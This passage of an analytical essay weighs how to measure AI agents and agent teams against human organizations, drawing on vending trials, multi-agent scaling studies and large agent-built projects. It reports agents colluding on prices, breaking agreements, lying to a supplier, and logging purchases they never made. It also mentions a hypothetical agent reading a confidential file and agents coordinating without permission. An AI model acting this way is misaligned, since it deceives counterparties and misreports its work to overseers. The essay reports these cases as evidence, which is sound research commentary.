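The accounts published so far don't show whether these businesses make money. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* gives sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor for another agent, Mona, but not the period or the costs. Petersson, a founder whose company builds these systems, told Lichtenberg that he doubts people could run the office vending machine much better than AI. He also said that the shop and café are messier and that agents do better in simpler businesses.

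In a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune, an agent called Vendo had to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana and wasn't deceived by a forged letter, so it was much harder to fool than the earlier agent Claudius. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and it recorded purchases that it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

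Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one, to find out where the AI fails. This would come closer to measuring a headcount equivalent than any vending machine test, since the AI would face the same problems as a staff of known size. But a shadow copy wouldn't reveal the effects of the AI's decisions. If the AI sets a lower price than the real company, nobody finds out how many more customers would have bought the product.

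### What profit measures

Suppose an agent makes a hundred sales, earning $1 on each of the first 99 and losing $150 on the last. A test that counts profitable sales gives it 99%, but the business has lost $51. Profit reflects how much each mistake costs. It also reflects missed opportunities, such as the $100 offer for the soft drinks, which a test with a fixed list of tasks would include only if its designers had thought of it.

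Profit also depends on factors unrelated to ability. Claudius, for example, was selling a soft drink for $3 next to a refrigerator where employees could get it free. A good location or a lack of competitors can make a mediocre manager look excellent. Profit doesn't measure an organization's size either, since a shop with one employee can make more money than a factory with a hundred.

Measuring agents by business results can also reward dishonesty. In the simulation that Claude Opus 5 won, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 also pretended to cooperate and broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). AI Engineer's account of Petersson's talk describes an agent that told a supplier a competitor had made a lower offer, when none had. Nobody had instructed the agents to collude or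 deceive.

A human company that obeyed price-fixing laws might have made less money than Opus 5. Counting all of the $11,182 as business ability would therefore break the requirement that both sides deliver the same output to the same standard.

### Technical and organizational difficulty

Unlike a vending machine, most firms have more than one decision-maker. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., November 2026) argues that working among other people is difficult in a way that most benchmarks don't test. The team is from Mercor, which runs the APEX tests, and Copenhagen Business School.

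The technical difficulty of a task is how hard it is for someone who already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to obtain those things from others. For example, an employee in human resources may have to determine people's official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may conflict or be confidential. A hard engineering problem with a complete specification has high technical difficulty but little organizational difficulty, because the engineer doesn't need to consult anyone.

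They identify six dimensions of organizational difficulty and had Claude Opus 5.5 check the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks for each one.

| Dimension | Example of the difficulty | Benchmarks that include it | TheAgentCompany | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | One team's output is another's input | 19 | Yes | No |
| Information | Colleagues hold the facts, or sources conflict | 66 | Yes | No |
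| Authority | Someone else has to approve a decision | 27 | No | No |
| Timing | Work has to wait for a reply or meet a deadline | 34 | No | Yes |
| Incentives | People want different outcomes | 44 | Yes | Yes |
| Changing conditions | Requirements change during the work | 45 | No | Yes |

Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23%, include any of the six features. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none. The share is rising, from one in 49 among benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those from 2026. These figures are based on the papers alone, so they may miss features that the papers don't describe. When Barres and colleagues repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the labels matched, so the method is consistent, though the labels could still be wrong.

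The six dimensions come from organization theory, not from data on where agents fail. Interdependence, for example, draws on the sociologist James Thompson's 1967 work, and dispersed information on Friedrich Hayek's from 1945. The case for treating organizational difficulty as separate is also conceptual. A job can be hard in one way and easy in the other, but a model that reasons better may also be better at working out whom to ask. If so, the two abilities would improve together, and ordinary benchmarks would be a reasonable guide to both.

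τ²-bench, a customer-service test that Barres helped to create, compares an agent that can do everything itself with one that has to guide a customer through some steps of the same task. Having to guide the customer lowered success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. Repeating the comparison with several generations of models would show whether this drop shrinks as technical ability improves.

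#### From a vending machine to a firm with departments

Adding more vending machines wouldn't test whether agents can run a large firm. A hundred machines in separate offices would need more staff than one, but like the 1,000 maths problems, they would mostly repeat the same small job. Departments in a large firm have to keep adjusting to one another. The sales team's forecast determines how much the factory makes, the factory's costs affect the price, and the price changes the forecast. Imas and colleagues describe current models as still fairly poor at such coordination, and Vendo's trouble with simultaneous orders suggests that even one busy department could be a challenge.

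Authority is the only dimension that neither TheAgentCompany nor Vending-Bench 2 includes. Project Vend tested it, partly by accident, when Claudius tried to hire a guard and mistook an employee for the chief executive. Most benchmarks that include authority give the agent a written policy or require someone's confirmation. In real companies, the price of a purchase can determine who has to approve it, and the person with the formal right to decide may rely on someone who knows more.

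Barres and colleagues also distinguish organizational navigation from organizational conduct. Navigation means recognizing who has the information, who can decide and what depends on what, then acting accordingly. Conduct means respecting the organization's rules on matters such as confidentiality and the right of others to make a decision. Claudius failed at navigation when it offered someone a job without knowing that it couldn't. Opus 5 understood its rivals well enough to exploit them, so its failure was one of conduct.

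A single score can hide the difference between how well an agent navigates a company's systems and how well it behaves in them. An agent that works out an employee's correct start date by opening a confidential file it shouldn't read would pass a test that checks only the date. A test for use in companies would need to score navigation and conduct separately, because better navigation could make bad conduct more effective.

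## Controlled experiments on teams of agents

Nobody can tell from Anthropic's shop how much the extra agents contributed, because too much else changed at the same time. To measure that, researchers have to give a lone agent and a team the same tasks, tools and underlying model. They also have to decide how much compute each may use, and that choice can determine which performs better.

### What to hold equal

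Suppose a lone agent solves 40% of a set of problems using 100,000 tokens on each, and a team of four solves 50% when every member has 100,000. The team has used four times as many tokens, and the lone agent might also have reached 50% with 400,000. A fair comparison of ways to use a fixed number of tokens gives both sides the same total, so each team member would get 25,000.

This test is stricter than the one Imas and colleagues propose, which holds computing per copy fixed and lets the total grow with the team. A team can pass their test and fail this one. If the scaling exponent γ is 0.5, for example, four agents achieve what one agent would with twice its usual tokens, which is better than one agent with its usual tokens but worse than one agent with four times as many. A tie at equal total computing is therefore a good result for a team, since it means that dividing the work did not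 reduce the team's performance.

Teams that use the same number of tokens can also spend very different amounts of money. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses its smartest models to plan a job and usually gives the pieces to faster, cheaper models. When its agents rebuilt the database program SQLite with various mixes of models, the quality was similar but the costs varied enormously. A team with cheap workers could therefore win a comparison at equal cost even if it lost one at equal tokens.

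### Four ways to organize a team

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by Google Research, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tests a single agent against four kinds of team:

- In an *independent* team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs together.
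- In a *centralized* team, one agent (the orchestrator) hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- In a *decentralized* team, every agent can message every other, and they debate until they agree.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using nine models and six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Every design had the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps.

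The results for four of the benchmarks, averaged over the models, were:

| Task | Success of a lone agent | Best team, relative to the lone agent | Worst team, relative to the lone agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
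| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The 81% is a relative gain, from 34.9% of the financial tasks to 63.1%. A lone agent searched the news, then company filings, and used up its steps before it had looked widely enough. A team could look at several things at once. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post about the study, gives the example of separate agents analyzing revenue, costs and comparable companies.

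In the planning tasks, agents make objects in the game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about this three-step task.

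On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, every team did 2% to 15% worse than a lone agent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better and centralized teams did 19% worse. These two results are less certain because each combination had only 20 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Teams and lone agents with the same maximum number of steps can still use different amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead, relative to a lone agent, of 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralized ones and 515% for hybrids. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computing. The losses on planning are harder to attribute to this difference, since the teams did worse despite the overhead.

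#### When a lone agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well each combination would perform. According to this model, extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks, since there is less room for improvement and the overhead of coordination remains.

The effect of the 45% threshold is hard to separate from the effect of task structure. Planning is sequential, and lone agents also scored above 45% on it, so either fact could explain why teams did worse. Lone agents scored above 45% on office tasks too, but decentralized teams still did slightly better. Six benchmarks are too few to distinguish the two explanations easily.

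The statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance. An earlier version, fitted to 180 combinations on four benchmarks, explained 51%, according to Kim and Liu. The model is much better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It correctly predicts the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. In tests with newer AI models, Kim and colleagues found consistent preferences among designs.

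Kim and Liu expect smarter models to increase the need for teams. The 45% threshold seems to imply the opposite, since a better model will exceed it on more tasks. Both could be right if people give better models harder work, on which a single agent again fails most of the time.

### What the failure figures measure

The study's most quoted finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. This can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a lone agent, because a lone agent already fails 43% of the planning tasks, and a team that failed all of them would fail only 2.3 times as often.

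The figure of 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work arises when agents fail to coordinate, based on the text they produced while working. When Kim and colleagues measured failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The comparison between designs still supports having someone check the work. But the independent teams were an especially weak form of organization, which few human managers would use, because the final step joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

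*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published by Cemri and colleagues in March 2025, is also widely cited. Imas and colleagues cite it for the finding that agent teams fail on 41% to 87% of tasks. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in how people specified and designed the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent may lose information that another agent passed on, or a team may declare a job finished without testing it. People who classified the same failures separately mostly agreed, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

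The classification is useful for diagnosing a team, but the failure rates don't show whether teamwork made the agents do worse. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, for example, centralized teams failed 37% of the time, but lone agents failed 65% of the time. The teams that Cemri and colleagues examined also used models from early 2025 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's.

### A lone agent with the whole budget

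In April 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford tested whether teams of agents have any advantage over a single agent when both use the same amount of computing. They used four models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Next Gen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* summarizes the result as a single agent matching or beating the team while spending less. According to The Decoder, the researchers tried five kinds of team, including chains of agents, debates and ensembles, and the single agent was almost always best or tied for best.

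Their explanation is that each handoff can lose information. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, the second agent knows no more about the document than the first, and may know less because the summary leaves things out. A single agent keeps everything in one line of reasoning.

This argument assumes that an agent can make good use of all the text it is given. Tran and Kiela found exceptions where it can't, because the text is very long or partly corrupted. In those cases, a team can do better by giving each member a smaller, cleaner portion.

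The result also depends on the kind of task, and organizations do a lot of both step-by-step reasoning and information gathering. In a reasoning question, each step builds on the last and the answer is usually short, so a second agent can do little except repeat or check the first one's thinking. Kim and colleagues' financial tasks are easier to divide because agents gather information from many places.

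### How output grows with the number of agents

Comparing one agent with one team doesn't show what happens as the team grows. Toby Ord estimated this in *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026). He views swarms as a new form of inference scaling, which means getting better results by using more computation on a problem after the model has been trained (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*).

Ord compared how many tokens a single agent and a swarm need to reach the same performance. He found that *n* agents using *k* tokens each perform as well as one agent using *n*^γ · *k* tokens. (He writes λ for γ and calls it the "stepping on toes" parameter, an economics term for what is lost when many people work on the same problem.) His estimates of γ range from 0.48 to 0.68. Clark's account doesn't name the models or tasks behind them.

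In one of Ord's examples, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a lone agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the lone agent, and working in parallel, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time. That corresponds to a γ of about 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2.

For larger teams, the range implies:

| Agents | Lone agents' worth of tokens | Time to match a lone agent | Total tokens to match a lone agent |
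|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 to 2.6 | 39% to 51% | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 21% to 33% | 2.1 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 to 23 | 4% to 11% | 4 to 11 times |

A hundred agents thus do the work of about 9 to 23 agents whose efforts add up without loss. Even this range may overstate their output, because the exponent converts agents into tokens, and a single agent given 23 times as many tokens usually doesn't produce 23 times as much on hard problems.

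However, Imas and colleagues warn that the estimate probably understates the economic value of teams because it ignores speed. If a job would take a lone agent 30 days, a hundred agents could finish it in 1.3 to 3.3 days, using 4 to 11 times as many tokens. A customer who needs the result this week could not use the lone agent at any price. A headcount equivalent accounts for speed because it sets a deadline.

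#### Comparing agents with people

The figure of 9 to 23 isn't a headcount equivalent, because human teams also lose output as they grow. If one agent matches one person, and people have a scaling exponent of γ_H, then *n* agents match *m* people when

m^(γ_H) = n^γ, or m = n^(γ/γ_H).

If people and agents have the same exponent, a hundred agents match a hundred people, however low that exponent is. With a human exponent of 0.75, which Imas and colleagues chose for illustration, a hundred agents match between 19 and 65 people. Clark reports that swarms seem to behave much like human teams in this respect. If so, diminishing returns alone are a weak reason to expect agents to fall short of organizations.

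Human exponents are hard to measure too, and they vary with the work. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted an exponent of 0.55 to a rope-pulling experiment that Max Ringelmann published in 1913, with groups of up to eight people. With that exponent, eight people pull about three times as hard as one.

The exponents were far lower for AI agents debating answers, at 0.13 for maths problems and 0.01 for questions on academic subjects. At these exponents, a hundred agents are worth 1.8 agents on the maths problems and hardly more than one on the academic questions.

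The likely reason is that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted a formula from survey statistics, where people who resemble one another give less information than the same number of strangers. If ρ measures how alike the agents are, the effective number of agents is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. With their estimate of 0.85 for the academic questions, no number of agents is worth more than 1.2. With 0.56 for the maths problems, the limit is 1.8.

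A debate is an extreme case because all the agents do the same job, so adding agents mostly duplicates work. These exponents show how little a second opinion from the same model adds, but they provide almost no evidence about agents that divide a job into different parts.

#### A test on building web applications

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) examines work that agents do divide. Teams of various sizes built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose, while total tokens kept increasing.

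The study treats eight agents as an efficient team size. Because the agents work in parallel, tokens per agent roughly indicate how long the job takes, so eight is probably closer to the fastest size than to the cheapest.

Brooks's argument about pairs of workers gives one possible explanation. If the work itself takes *a* tokens and each pair of agents uses *c* tokens to stay consistent, the tokens per agent are

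a/n + c(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when *n* = √(2a/c). A best size of eight would mean that the work takes 32 times as many tokens as coordinating one pair. For an application four times as large, with the same cost per pair, the best size would double to sixteen. An optimum of eight is therefore specific to these projects and this way of organizing them, and a larger product could justify a larger team.

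### Whether the task, the design or the model sets the limit

Some limits clearly belong to the task. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates a job as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a job has 40 one-hour steps and the longest chain of dependent steps is ten steps long. No team can finish in less than ten hours, so a team can be at most four times as fast as a lone agent. The maximum speedup is a thousandfold for the 1,000 separate maths problems, and no speedup is possible for the twenty-hour repair. One value of γ can't describe all three jobs, which is a good reason to be wary of treating Ord's range as a fixed property of AI.

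Team design explains much of the rest. In Kim and colleagues' web searches, the same models did 35% worse than a lone agent in one kind of team and 9% better in another. The worst result, the 70% loss on planning, arose because the experiment required a team for a job that a competent manager would have given to one agent.

The four tasks in the table of Kim and colleagues' results provide an estimate of how much that choice matters. A lone agent has an average success rate of 46.6% across them. A company that always used a centralized team would average 46.3%. If it chose the best option for each kind of task, including a lone agent for planning, it would average 55.3%. That last figure is slightly optimistic because it assumes the company always chooses correctly, but the statistical model's 87% accuracy suggests the company could come close.

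Newer models increasingly make this choice themselves. Mollick expected that people would have to design organizations of agents carefully, as they would a company. He now considers that one of his larger mistakes, because AI turned out to be able to learn how to organize work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that teams coordinated by elaborate prompts would be replaced by agents trained to cooperate. If that is happening, experiments that impose a fixed team on 2025 models will underestimate what current models can do.

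Training hasn't solved the problem, though. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, agents that train together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the job. In a September 2026 interview they cite, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and mainly credits single agents' ability to work for a long time. Brown was discussing far stronger models than those Kim and colleagues or the Stanford researchers tested in their main experiments.

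Naam (2026) similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mostly add speed, by solving many problems at once, and that their benefit on harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. For many organizations, speed is most of what extra staff provide. A payroll department, for example, hires a second clerk to process more payslips, without expecting two clerks to understand tax law better than one.

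The advantage of a lone agent may also shrink on very long jobs. Ord points out in a comment that scaling curves usually stop before an agent fills its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol). After that, the agent has to continue from a summary of its earlier work, and Ord guesses that extra tokens then help it less. Swarms might become competitive at that point, though their members have to rely on summaries of one another's work, which may be no better. The Stanford exception for long texts also suggests that length may reduce a lone agent's advantage.

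Few controlled experiments have used models from the second half of 2026, which can do jobs long enough to test Ord's guess. A good experiment would give a project of several million tokens to one agent, then give the same project and total budget to a team whose size and structure the models choose. It would repeat this with larger budgets and record both time and quality. Without such results, it seems reasonable to treat 0.48 to 0.68 as a rough estimate for fairly short tasks with a shared goal, and to expect values near 1 for work that splits cleanly and near 0 for work that doesn't split.

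## Large projects completed by many agents

Controlled experiments mostly give agents short tasks because researchers must repeat each one many times. Since early 2026, AI companies have published single projects that would normally take a team weeks or longer. None of these projects included a single agent doing the same work for comparison, so they are poor evidence about what teamwork adds. But their output is large enough to compare with an organization's.

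### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language at Anthropic in early 2026. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

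No agent was in charge. To claim a job, an agent created a text file naming it, which kept the others from choosing the same one. When it finished, it merged its code with everyone else's and deleted the file. Merges often conflicted, but the agents could resolve the conflicts themselves.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this himself by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC and only the rest with the new one. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could hunt for a different bug.

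Carlini put most of his effort into such tests and into the agents' working environment. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to block those changes. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which produce the final program, remained unreliable, and the compiler still relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced also ran less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimization turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

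### A browser and a database

Cursor, the coding company, tried a similar system of claims in which all its agents shared one file, but twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Most of the time, they were waiting for access to the file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that removing the locks revealed another problem: agents without a leader avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes.

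Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them. A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents organized this way worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin does not give a price but says that Cursor's agents have used trillions of tokens. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that no human had intervened during the week, as Goldman (2026) reported in January. Lin later conceded that it fell far short of polished software.

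In July, Cursor tried a project that was easier to grade. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes agents rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents that this test existed. After four hours, teams using four combinations of models passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and all of them eventually passed the whole test. The cost ranged from $1,339 to $10,565.

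Cursor also ran its older system on the same job. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm submitted 68,000 changes, about 70 times the new swarm's rate, before Cursor paused the run in the second hour. The number of changes would be a misleading measure of productivity, because the old swarm also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and 1,173 different agents edited a single file. It also wrote three separate packages for handling database queries because planners lacked information about each other's decisions.

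The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Its planners recorded decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent settled conflicts between workers. Cursor's engineers had designed these rules and built a new system for storing the agents' changes. The test checks only whether query answers are correct, so a perfect score is little evidence of speed or of whether data would survive a power cut. Lin thought the code looked great at first glance but hadn't examined it closely.

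### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof about fluid flow took far more computing than Carlini's compiler. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at a time and generated roughly 130 billion tokens, more than 900 times as many as Carlini's agents did. The group had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

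OpenAI's researchers steered the search. They began with all the open Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions, and a few easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Then nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the new solution. Later they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

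The price is uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars", while the headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives more than $40 million. The higher figure is about $300 per million output tokens. One estimate may reflect OpenAI's computing cost and the other what a customer would pay.

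### How to estimate the human effort

Nobody hired a human team to repeat any of these projects, so estimates of the human effort the agents replaced come from expert opinion, similar past projects or formulas.

Expert opinion is quick but vague. Carlini says $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler himself, let alone with a team. If an experienced engineer costs $15,000 a month, that implies only that he would need well over six weeks. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce (quoted by Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*). Cotra estimates that the compiler and the browser would each take a person "many weeks or months". Lin says projects like Cursor's take human teams months.

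Numbers from past projects are firmer, if they measure the right thing. ArtCraft is a set of open-source programs that imitate commercial software such as Adobe's. A small team started it with coding agents in autumn 2026, and outside contributors soon joined. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes a study of the project by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch. Within six weeks, the first seven programs averaged about half a million lines of code and 300 contributors each. Popular projects from before AI took about three years to reach 300 contributors.

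People joined ArtCraft 26 times as fast as earlier projects, but that rate also depends on publicity. It doesn't show that six weeks of ArtCraft produced what earlier projects produced in three years. Bug fixes made up 30% to 40% of the changes, so much of the effort went into repairing existing code.

Formulas based on lines of code look the most precise. The best known is COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its basic form, the effort for a small team doing familiar work is

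E = 2.4 · K^1.05

person-months, where *K* is the number of lines in thousands. For software under tight technical constraints, the formula is E = 3.6 · K^1.20. The compiler's 100,000 lines come to 302 person-months by the first formula and 904 by the second, or 25 to 75 years of one person's work. The browser's million lines come to at least 280 years, which is a lot for something that kind of works.

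The SQLite experiment shows that this method rewards redundant code. In three of Cursor's runs, the agents produced databases that passed the entire test, with 64,305, 9,908 and 4,645 lines of code. The first COCOMO formula values them at about 190, 27 and 12 person-months. The swarm that wrote the most redundant code would get credit for sixteen times as much work as the swarm that wrote the least. People also write redundant code, but Boehm fitted his formulas to human projects, in which every extra line took someone time to write.

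### Two headcounts for the compiler

The headcount equivalent of the compiler depends on both the estimate of effort and the deadline. Suppose first that an experienced compiler engineer could write it alone in six months, which is consistent with what Carlini and Cotra say. Then suppose instead that COCOMO's lower figure of 302 person-months is right. If the work divides perfectly, the number of people needed is:

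| Deadline | If the job takes 6 person-months | If the job takes 302 person-months |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months (COCOMO's usual schedule for this size) | 1 | 14 |
| 6 months | 1 | About 50 |
| 2 weeks (the agents' time) | About 13 | About 650 |

With a six-month deadline, the compiler is therefore equivalent to the work of one engineer or of a company of fifty. The two-week figures are minimums, because teams lose time to coordination. A team of 650 probably couldn't write a compiler in two weeks at all, and if it couldn't, the headcount equivalent for that deadline is undefined.

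The lower estimate seems more accurate. COCOMO estimates the effort of designing, writing and testing a finished product, whereas the compiler had a textbook design and several missing parts. Lattner's comparison with undergraduates also suggests a few people rather than fifty. Carlini's own time should be subtracted from the total, though he doesn't say how many hours he spent. The existing tests and GCC don't reduce the total, because a human team could have used them too.

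### Why counting agents doesn't work

Counting the agents avoids all these assumptions but measures only the agents' time. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would be 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper limit, since OpenAI moved some of the agents onto the project partway through.

The 440 years measure how much agent time OpenAI used, not the size of the organization it matched. If OpenAI had run 20,000 agents and half had contributed nothing, the figure would have been 880 years for the same proof.

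Counting tokens is no better than counting agent-hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) converted the 130 billion tokens into 4,000 years of one person thinking full time. That is nine times the figure from agent-hours because Patel's conversion implies that a person thinks at about 4.5 tokens a second, while each agent averaged about 41. About 91,000 people would have to work 88 hours each to do 4,000 years of thinking. Nobody supposes that 91,000 mathematicians, or 10,000, could have solved a problem in two working weeks that had been open for about 90 years.

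A forecast by Brown implies a far smaller number. According to *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, 许's Chinese account of the interview, Brown measures mathematical problems by how long they take a human mathematician. By that measure, the problems AI can solve have become about ten times as long each year. They reached 100 minutes in 2025, with AI's first gold-medal-standard result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown used this trend to predict that AI would solve a Millennium problem around 2028. Three more tenfold increases would bring the length to about 1,700 hours, less than one working year.

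Perhaps 1,700 hours is a reasonable guess for a mathematician who takes the right route from the start. It can't include all the wrong turns people took over the decades, while the agents' tokens include the wrong turns the agents took. The estimates of 4,000 years and less than one year are so far apart partly because they measure different things, and neither gives the size of a research institute that could have found the proof.

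### How much the agents' coordination contributed

Brown works on systems of many agents but, according to 许's transcript, wouldn't give them even 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. Imas and colleagues apply the 10% figure to recent breakthroughs in general. Brown mainly credits the strength of the model.

This is an informed judgment, not a measurement. OpenAI hadn't tested how long a single agent would need for the same proof, and Brown says that experiments with thousands of agents cost too much to repeat systematically. It's also unclear how to divide the credit when a result requires both a strong model and many copies of it.

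The number of agents also affects how quickly the work gets done. If Ord's range for the scaling exponent held at this size, 10,000 agents would match one agent using about 83 to 525 times as many tokens as each of them used. Working at the same pace, the single agent would need between ten months and five years. This is a rough illustration, because Ord's range comes from much smaller teams. But Brown could be right that the model deserves most of the credit, even though nobody would have had a proof in September without the other 9,999 agents.

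Coordination may also help agents find security flaws in software that they would miss working independently. Anthropic compared a swarm that chose where to look with independent agents that were each assigned an area in advance. In the core parts of the code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, but they had only 12 flaws in common. The swarm found different flaws partly because its members built tools and specialized. Agents can also coordinate without permission, as they did during an evaluation in July 2026.

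The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had a simpler human organization. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's Claude model towards the proof and released the result in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One guide was therefore enough for a problem at least as famous as Navier–Stokes. This fits Brown's emphasis on the model, though the two efforts used different models on different problems. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so the result doesn't show that Claude replaced an institute of any particular size. The proof's length doesn't help estimate that size either, because the first version had 17 million lines of Lean and a version posted days later had 76,000.

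### Which projects get published

Companies have more reason to publish their successes than their failures. Suppose ten companies each attempt a project that would take fifty people, and two succeed. If only the successes are published, readers will see two results, each worth the work of fifty people, but the average attempt was worth the work of ten.

Even these accounts, which are fairly open about such selection, show signs of it. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series, most of which could barely produce a working compiler. Cursor dropped GPT-5.6 Sol from its database experiment because the agents went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the instructions. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion tokens in total, more than half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Of those other problems, the only one OpenAI reported solving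 in the announcement was the related question about fluids without viscosity.

The projects also had unusually exact specifications before the work began. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem defines what counts as a solution, and the 835-page SQLite manual describes what the database should do. A C compiler has to accept the same programs as existing compilers. Nobody had to find out what customers wanted or decide whether the product was worth making. The models had probably seen the code of other compilers, browsers and databases in training, so they weren't starting from nothing even with the internet cut off.

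Most of the agents could check their progress too. Carlini's agents had test suites and GCC, and Lean could confirm a finished proof. The SQLite agents are a partial exception. They could compile their code and compare its behavior with the manual, but they didn't know about the test Cursor used to grade them.

OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT is a less extreme case. Its engineers built it in six weeks with Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), a report of a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang. Because the product was new, they couldn't copy its specification from an existing one. Yang described engineers as managers of agents, with several layers of tests and people reviewing changes in batches. The problems he listed included sloppy code and unsafe actions.

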